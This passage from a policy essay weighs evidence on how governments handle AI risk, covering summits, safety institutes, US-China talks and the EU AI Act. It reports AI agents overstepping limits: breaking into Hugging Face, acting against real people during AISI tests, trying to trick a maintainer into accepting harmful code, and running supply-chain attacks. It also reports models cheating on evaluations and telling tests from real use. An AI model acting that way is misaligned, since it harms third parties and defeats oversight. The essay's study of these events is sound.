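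Barnett's evidence was mainly the timing, which doesn't rule out that the campaigners and the new models both contributed. The campaigners had been making their case for years, and the new models may have given them an audience. The test is whether the event would have happened without the movement. If not, institutions still deserve some credit for listening, but the event is weaker evidence of what they will do unprompted.

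Memory also distorts the choice of events. In an experiment in *Associative Memory and Belief Formation* (Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann), participants saw good and bad news about imaginary companies, and the same news always came with the same story and image. A new item made them remember more of the earlier news that agreed with it, so they overreacted. People could easily do the same after an AI system breaks into a company's computers, recalling earlier failures of oversight but few of the occasions when somebody tested a model, found a problem and fixed it.

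The remedy is to set a rule for which events count before looking at how they turned out. The rule might cover every AI safety summit, every safety bill that reached a floor vote and every company that signed a particular pledge. It will bring in many dull cases, such as a regulator that met its deadline or a company that published its safety report on time, and bills that failed without press coverage.

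## Reading the AI summits

Governments have held four international summits on AI since November 2023, about nine months apart on average. Each ended with a non-binding declaration. These declarations are therefore announcements, and each is weak evidence on its own. They are more useful in sequence, because we can check the promises governments made at one summit against the next.

| Summit | Endorsed by | US | Britain | China | Catastrophe or loss of control in the text |
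|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Loss of control, in some detail |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes | Neither |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at publication | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

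China did not sign the only summit text that discusses loss of control in detail, and the text with the most signatures doesn't mention loss of control.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments, AI companies, academics and campaigners to Bletchley Park. The American and Chinese governments both signed the resulting declaration, as James and Suleiman (2023) reported in *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI*. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that doesn't do what people want. They promised to build a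 shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop policies in their own countries, and to meet again in 2024.

This should have changed the view of anyone who thought governments would ignore the danger, but it hardly distinguished the "ineffective" hypothesis from the "adequate" one. A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pleased by the number and importance of the signatories and hoped that "international agreements with teeth" would follow. That is a reasonable statement of the "adequate" hypothesis's prediction that later texts would commit governments to more.

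At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met by video and adopted a declaration, published by the UK government, that noted new safety commitments by AI companies and backed the safety institutes that several of the countries were founding. The next day's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) was more specific. Ministers described models that might "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also undertook to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without added safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

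Of all the promises made at the four summits, this one is the easiest to test. The Bletchley promises were too vague to test easily. Governments met again, and an interim scientific report came out days before Seoul, but nobody checked which signatories had written the policies they had promised.

The fact that the Seoul summit took place is very little evidence about civilisational adequacy, since the governments at Bletchley had already said they would meet again. The summits' theme had also begun to broaden. The Korea Economic Institute, a Washington research body, notes that Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, promoted the meeting with a joint article about "innovation, safety, and inclusivity".

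### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. The final statement commended the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, then dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and cooperation. It did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control, and it set no thresholds.

The theme changed for ordinary reasons. The host sets the agenda, and France, which has an AI company in Mistral, wanted investment. India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. A government whose country builds no frontier models can contribute little to a discussion of how to test them, but it can gain a lot from one about access. Any meeting that grew from 28 signatories to 88 would probably have changed in the same way.

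The United States and Britain refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI three weeks earlier. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little on "harder questions around national security". Britain's stated reason may not have been the real one, and some critics suspected it of following Washington.

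The two refusals to sign the Paris statement deserve less weight than they usually get. People often cite them as the moment when international cooperation on AI safety failed, but the statement contained nothing that would have made a catastrophe less likely, so two more signatures would not have reduced the risk. Anyone who lowered their estimate of civilisational adequacy when the United States refused to sign in Paris should also have raised it when the United States signed in New Delhi a year later, but hardly anybody did.

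The missing thresholds matter more than the refusals, though the missed deadline got far less press. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adequate society would have produced the proposals on time 60 per cent of the time, an ineffective one 20 per cent and an inattentive one 5 per cent. An ineffective society would then be twice as likely as an adequate one to miss the deadline. In the earlier worked example, the failure would lower the adequacy estimate to 12 per cent, after the declaration had raised it to 21.

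India's AI Impact Summit drew a large crowd. According to the Swiss government, President Guy Parmelin met the Estonian president, the Finnish prime minister and Britain's deputy prime minister on the sidelines. The New Delhi declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI, and its safety provisions are mainly voluntary. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it required little. The summit produced neither the Seoul thresholds nor a new date for them.

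The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and safe use appears in the second of its two priorities, after prosperity. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports Parmelin as saying that the summit will concentrate on international law and common rules, and that the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028. Common rules would bring the summits closer to Bletchley again. But an adequate response also needs speed, and the sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva will be the longest gap between summits so far.

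### Was the agenda abandoned, or did it move?

A pessimist can conclude that governments dropped the subject, because the summits removed the word "safety" from their title and any mention of catastrophe from their text, and the one promise with a deadline lapsed.

On a more charitable account, the summits did their job by getting the work started, and specialists then took it over: the safety institutes test models, EU officials enforce a law, scientists assess the evidence, and the United States and China talk privately about what concerns them most. A two-day meeting of dozens of countries can't test a model or fine a company. On this account, there is little reason to complain that a conference no longer discusses work that now has permanent staff.

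The United Nations has also taken on some of this work. In the Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders looked forward to the report of a UN advisory body on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both have narrow mandates, since the panel may not prescribe policy and the resolution excludes military uses. When the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. These are small costly acts at best, since members must pay for the bodies and staff them. They are evidence against inattention, at least outside Washington, but do little to show whether the response is "ineffective" or "adequate".

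The charitable account is about half right. The work of studying the danger did move to better places, but no body took over the task of getting governments to agree on the point at which a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. The EU can set conditions only for its own market. The task may have been premature, because scientists could not yet measure the relevant capabilities well enough. In that case we would expect governments to say so and set a later date.

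### The International AI Safety Report

The most durable product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report. It began at Bletchley, where governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, to lead a survey of the science. It summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it carries and how people might manage them, but doesn't recommend policies. About thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts to an advisory panel, and Britain provides the secretariat, but the report's authors control the content.

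The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn, and the second full edition, with more than a hundred contributors, came out in February 2026. The second edition reports that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use, which makes tests harder to trust. It also concludes that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at some of the abilities needed to do so, and that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

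The report is better evidence than any of the later declarations, because producing it takes money and a great deal of researchers' time. It also kept appearing after the original reason for it had weakened. The British government changed and the summits changed their theme, but the report still came out on schedule and still covered loss of control. An inattentive society would probably have let it lapse. The report even counts as tested performance on the narrow job of informing governments.

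The report is much weaker evidence for distinguishing "ineffective" from "adequate", because an ineffective society can read an excellent report without acting on it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Trump and Xi agreed there to start a dialogue between their governments. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to stop "non-state actors" getting hold of AI models.

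Officials held the first session in September, during trade talks, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, each government announced the arrangement in its own words (both versions are in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The two governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again in November and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't show that the two governments have agreed to worry about machines cleverer than people. China's version uses "AI" throughout, though its foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

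The presidents finished the summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The incident channel was still only a plan. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the steps needed to make it work in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff. He thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely trigger for using the channel. Such a break-in had already happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

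The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would advance the dialogue there. His aims included sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so the only evidence for it so far is Bessent's account. At the summit, Xi publicly called for AI to stay "under human control", while Trump said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The details of the incident channel had still not been settled that day, as Veja reported in *O pedido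 de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The governments then set the next session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report.

The dialogue is still an announcement, though a less predictable one than a fifth summit would be, because the two countries are fighting over chips and the Trump administration had spent more than a year rejecting international rules. The administration's agreement to talk is good evidence against inattention, and it should reassure anyone who took the Paris and New Delhi summits as a sign that governments had stopped caring about the danger.

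The US-China AI dialogue should raise an adequacy estimate only slightly, because even governments that will never restrain their own developers have reasons to talk. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials argue the talks give Washington a view of China's advances and weaknesses. The talks also depend on the wider relationship. Bessent and He Lifeng, his Chinese counterpart in the trade negotiations, lead the talks, and the current trade truce ends on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

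If he is wrong, it should be fairly easy to tell. A law in either country requiring companies to report incidents, so that the government has something to pass on, would be a costly act. If either government used the channel to tell the other about a runaway agent from one of its own companies, before the other found out for itself, that would be tested performance. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes a harder subject for the talks, which is what developers must do before they release a system. That is close to the question the ministers in Seoul promised to answer by February 2025.

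## Reading the government safety institutes

If specialists did take over the summits' work, much of it went to the safety institutes. An institute tests a model, ideally before the public can use it, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Its staff also try to defeat the model's safeguards and watch for behaviour that nobody asked for. They can then warn the developer in private, advise ministers or publish the results. The two best-known institutes, in Britain and the United States, have no legal power to forbid a release.

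Employing skilled people to run these tests is expensive. Each test also gives outsiders a chance to judge whether the institute is good at its job, which a summit cannot. Neither the spending nor the testing shows that anyone acts on the results.

### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, and by the following May AISI had more than 30 technical researchers. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, it became the AI Security Institute, according to a note on AISI's evaluation update of May 2024. The institute still works on loss of control, although its new name suggests a turn away from that and towards spies and criminals. In 2026 it has tested whether models would sabotage safety research and studied whether AI will become harder to oversee. It and its partners have also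 put together £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order created an AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order but kept the institute. On 3 June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's tasks still included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

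On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the US institute got its third name when CAISI became CAISSI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). It is still the same body with the same job, since the task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is almost word for word the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

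CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year loan, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. Some members of Congress tried to give CAISI much more, but a procedural rule in the House of Representatives caps what a bill can authorise at $20 million.

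The White House has also controlled the centre closely. In April 2026 it removed the new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The ban can't have been total, because NIST has continued to post guidance and assessments of Chinese models, including one in August. But the centre seems to have stopped publishing about American models, which an American testing body is best placed to examine.

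In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House will alter or bury awkward findings to please the industry. Others think a small office nobody listens to would benefit from being closer to the president, which could be true even if the critics are right.

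Institutes in other countries work with these two through a network whose members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. It began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026. The network helps its members test models in comparable ways, but it can't oblige a company or government to act on the results. Britain has separate partnerships with Canada, France, Australia and Germany.

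Both institutes have survived a change of government, which is better evidence of civilisational adequacy than their founding was. Britain's institute is still well funded and independent, but the American one has kept little besides its technical staff.

### Access to models before release

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, leading AI companies voluntarily promised to let governments test their next models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of them had not yet given AISI, the British institute, that access. AISI had said in February that it had begun testing models before release, but it first named models it had tested this way in November and December 2024. These were an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with the American institute.

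Access then became routine. In 2025 AISI described continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI, examined an unreleased version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, and signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 the American centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer now takes part, although the list leaves out Meta. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

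The access is also substantial, because developers often give testers versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that they can see what the underlying model can do. Anyone who dismissed the promise of access in the spring of 2024 should have changed their mind by now.

How far they should revise it depends on why the companies changed. A company that gives AISI access gets free work from expert testers and some credit with governments, and it gives up nothing it can't take back. We would expect companies to accept that bargain in an inadequate society as well as in an adequate one. Keeping the promise is therefore good evidence against the cynical view that companies will never give outsiders access, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an inspection they disliked.

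Testing before release may also come too late. After the incidents of summer 2026, AISI warned that capable agents can cause harm from inside a developer's or tester's systems before the public has access to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time. None of the promises about pre-release access specifies when in a model's development the government should first see it.

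### What AISI's tests have found

AISI tests models' hacking ability with 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In spring 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported the results. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a 32-step simulated break-in to a company's network, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts.

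With only ten attempts, the 2 could easily have been a 1 or a 4, and the gap between the top two models on the narrow tasks is too small to mean much. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 is harder to attribute to chance. AISI has run such tests on many models, so it can also track the trend. In 2026 it found that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone was doubling every few months. It also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of mostly six to ten months in 2025. If the newer lag holds, a government that spots a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

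In late July 2026, agents in one of AISI's own tests went outside their task and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, and this happened in 10 of its 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

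| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs in the table were not independent, so they don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves about one time in five. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. Yet agents also broke out of the task in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

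The institute's conduct is mixed evidence. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, published an account that embarrassed them, and asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an outside review. But the behaviour had gone on from 25 to 28 July before anyone noticed, because nobody was monitoring the test while it ran. A general security system caught it. AISI conceded that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

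AISI had reason to reconsider. On 21 July it had published its finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the week before. By October AISI had tightened its testing environment, though it said work remained. If a careful institute with good staff was this slow to act on its own warnings, less careful bodies will probably be slower.

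The most awkward finding for a developer came on 28 September, when AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks target software that other people's systems rely on.

OpenAI, by contrast, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both claims can be true, because OpenAI used its own tests, and a model could stay within its limits more often in general while breaking them more often in one kind of attack. That would be only mildly comforting. Without AISI, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

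### Whether a finding has changed a release

Small changes are likely. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, according to Transformer, and none that the American centre found. Companies that go to the trouble of listing a weakness have presumably fixed some of them, and NIST describes "voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its own agreements. But there is no public case of a company cancelling or postponing a release because an institute told it to. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks before AISI published its finding. (AISI also shares results with companies privately, so OpenAI may have known this one by then.)

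In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, which took them offline, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the centre was only peripheral to both decisions, even though the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the block and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended on a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who had influence with the president.

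The United States had a government willing to stop a model and a testing body that had examined it, but the two were hardly connected. A block reached that way is evidence that the state can act fast, but little evidence of whether it will block the right model next time or leave a safe one alone. The White House has since finalised a voluntary framework for testing models before release, in which CAISI has a role. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

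AISI, the stronger of the two institutes, has better connections. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. But most of the companies it tests are American. Britain has less power over them than the United States does, and little control over what they release elsewhere.

### Measurement without authority

There is a good case that the institutes are the strongest evidence so far for raising an adequacy estimate. Governments have funded them for three years, through changes in leadership and fashion. AISI has also become competent, which is rarer than being funded and much harder to fake. It has published findings that were unwelcome to its partners, including one about AISI itself.

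The objection is that an ineffective society could also have safety institutes and release the models regardless of what the tests found. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the American road-safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. The safety institutes test models and publish some of the results, but they don't set standards that developers have to meet.

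On the invented figures used earlier, a well-staffed testing body is 2.3 times as likely to exist in an adequate society as in an ineffective one. The probability that it gets a dangerous release stopped is 0.5 in an adequate society and 0.05 in an ineffective one. If no institute has done that by now, the probabilities of that failure are 0.5 and 0.95, a ratio of about 0.53. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 1.2, so the institutes would be no stronger evidence of adequacy than one summit declaration.

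That seems too harsh, because using 0.5 means assuming that an adequate society would have had an even chance of stopping a release by now. This makes sense only if some model was dangerous enough to stop, and perhaps none was. If that chance was only 20 per cent, the combined ratio rises to about 2, which is respectable. People who disagree about the institutes may therefore really disagree about whether OpenAI should have released Astra, or whether Anthropic should have released Mythos.

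The institutes also have a benefit that the ratios don't measure, because a legislature can give powers to an existing testing body much faster than it can build a new one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls CAISI the likely home of American AI regulation. He suggests that the Congress elected in November 2026 put proper funding for it into a bill that the president can hardly veto, such as the annual defence bill. This would be costly and easy to check, and the amount should be compared with the $20 million ceiling.

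## Reading the EU AI Act

The British and American institutes can test a frontier model only if its developer agrees. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, goes further. Since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to demand documents from a developer, examine a model, order changes, impose fines and keep a model off the European market. The law also burdens the EU itself, which has to pay for enforcement and put up with quarrels with the companies and with Washington. But it is odd evidence of adequacy, because the people who first drafted it weren't thinking about frontier AI.

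### How general-purpose models got into the law

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The drafters were thinking of AI built for one purpose, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. They sorted these systems by the harm their use could do, banned a few uses, put heavy duties on a "high-risk" group and left most of the rest alone. EIN Presswire's *The European Union AI Act* describes this as essentially product-safety regulation, which works when somebody can assess the risks of a product's single purpose. A large language model has no single purpose, and even one of the Act's architects in the European Parliament thought the approach ill-suited to AI models.

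National governments had started drafting clauses on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out, and in June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the developers of the underlying models. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising AI companies, stood to benefit. The Parliament's negotiators refused, and in December the two sides settled on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable.

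Only weeks earlier, all three governments had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. They may have sincerely believed both that frontier AI was dangerous and that codes of conduct would be enough. Even so, signing the declaration did not mean that they would support binding rules.

### What developers of the most capable models must do

The Act puts the most capable models in a class called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two routes into the class. A model is presumed to belong if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also add a model by its own decision. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class, and the Commission can change the criteria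 as the technology develops.

Computing power is a convenient measure because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But the amount used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the developer of such a model has four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model and the machines that hold it against attackers.

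Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list of risks that developers must address includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most arguments about p(doom) focus on these dangers. American and Chinese developers have the same duties as European ones if they sell their models in the EU.

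### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is about a page long and doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to fill in the detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies, while a company that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission some other way.

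Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. For reducing catastrophic risk, xAI's partial signature is nearly as good as a full one, because the chapters it left out cover only transparency and copyright.

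The signatures are weak evidence, because signing gives a company an easier way to satisfy a law it has to obey anyway. Meta refused to sign but still has to meet the same duties, which shows why the dispute of November 2023 mattered. If France, Germany and Italy had won, a company that disliked the code of conduct could have ignored it at first without penalty.

It is hard to tell how much the Code has changed what companies do. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to vetted partners, and that the Code recommends this kind of staged release. But Anthropic said it was worried about criminals using the model for hacking, a worry it would have had even without the Code.

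### Enforcement up to December 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish breaches. It can now impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

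The rules for inspections are surprisingly strong. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can have all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. If the danger is urgent, it can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding, before it opens formal proceedings. These rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers they regulate.

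So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. (Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.) Some asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Judging by these numbers, the EU's first use of its AI powers was mainly about copyright.

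Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, although Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". The difference hasn't mattered yet, because the companies that were asked about safety replied.

That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which put more strain on the system. On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

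On 6 November it sent the two companies more questions. Among other things, it asked how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies did report incidents, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If she is right about that, some incidents will go unreported even with a duty to report them, because companies can't report what they haven't noticed.

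In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* also quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information". After four months, the Commission has asked many questions but made no decision against a developer. Even a very determined regulator would probably have imposed no fines in that time, so the lack of one so far should barely affect anyone's adequacy estimate.

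There are better reasons to doubt that the Commission will use its full powers. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that an EU official admitted the bloc may hesitate to use them against American companies, because Europe depends on American technology. It also took the EU months to get Mythos for testing after the United States imposed export controls, and the official conceded that this could happen again. The Commission's legal right to inspect a model is less useful if another government can stop the developer from handing it over.

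### Whether the Act covers a model under test

Any case about the breaches may depend on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Because the agents escaped during tests, some lawyers argue that the companies broke no rule. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

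Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, agree that there is a gap. The Commission denies it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said officials can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market.

Both sides can cite the text. Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, which would be odd if development were wholly exempt. But the duty applies only to general-purpose models, and on a literal reading an unreleased research model isn't one yet. The exemption looks weaker for a model that was already on sale when its developer tested it. The Commission might also argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggest, that the breaches show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Only the EU's Court of Justice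 can settle the question authoritatively.

If the literal reading prevails, the Act will have a serious gap, because it won't cover the harm that AISI warned agents can do before release.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act before much of it had taken effect. The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply six days later.

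| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

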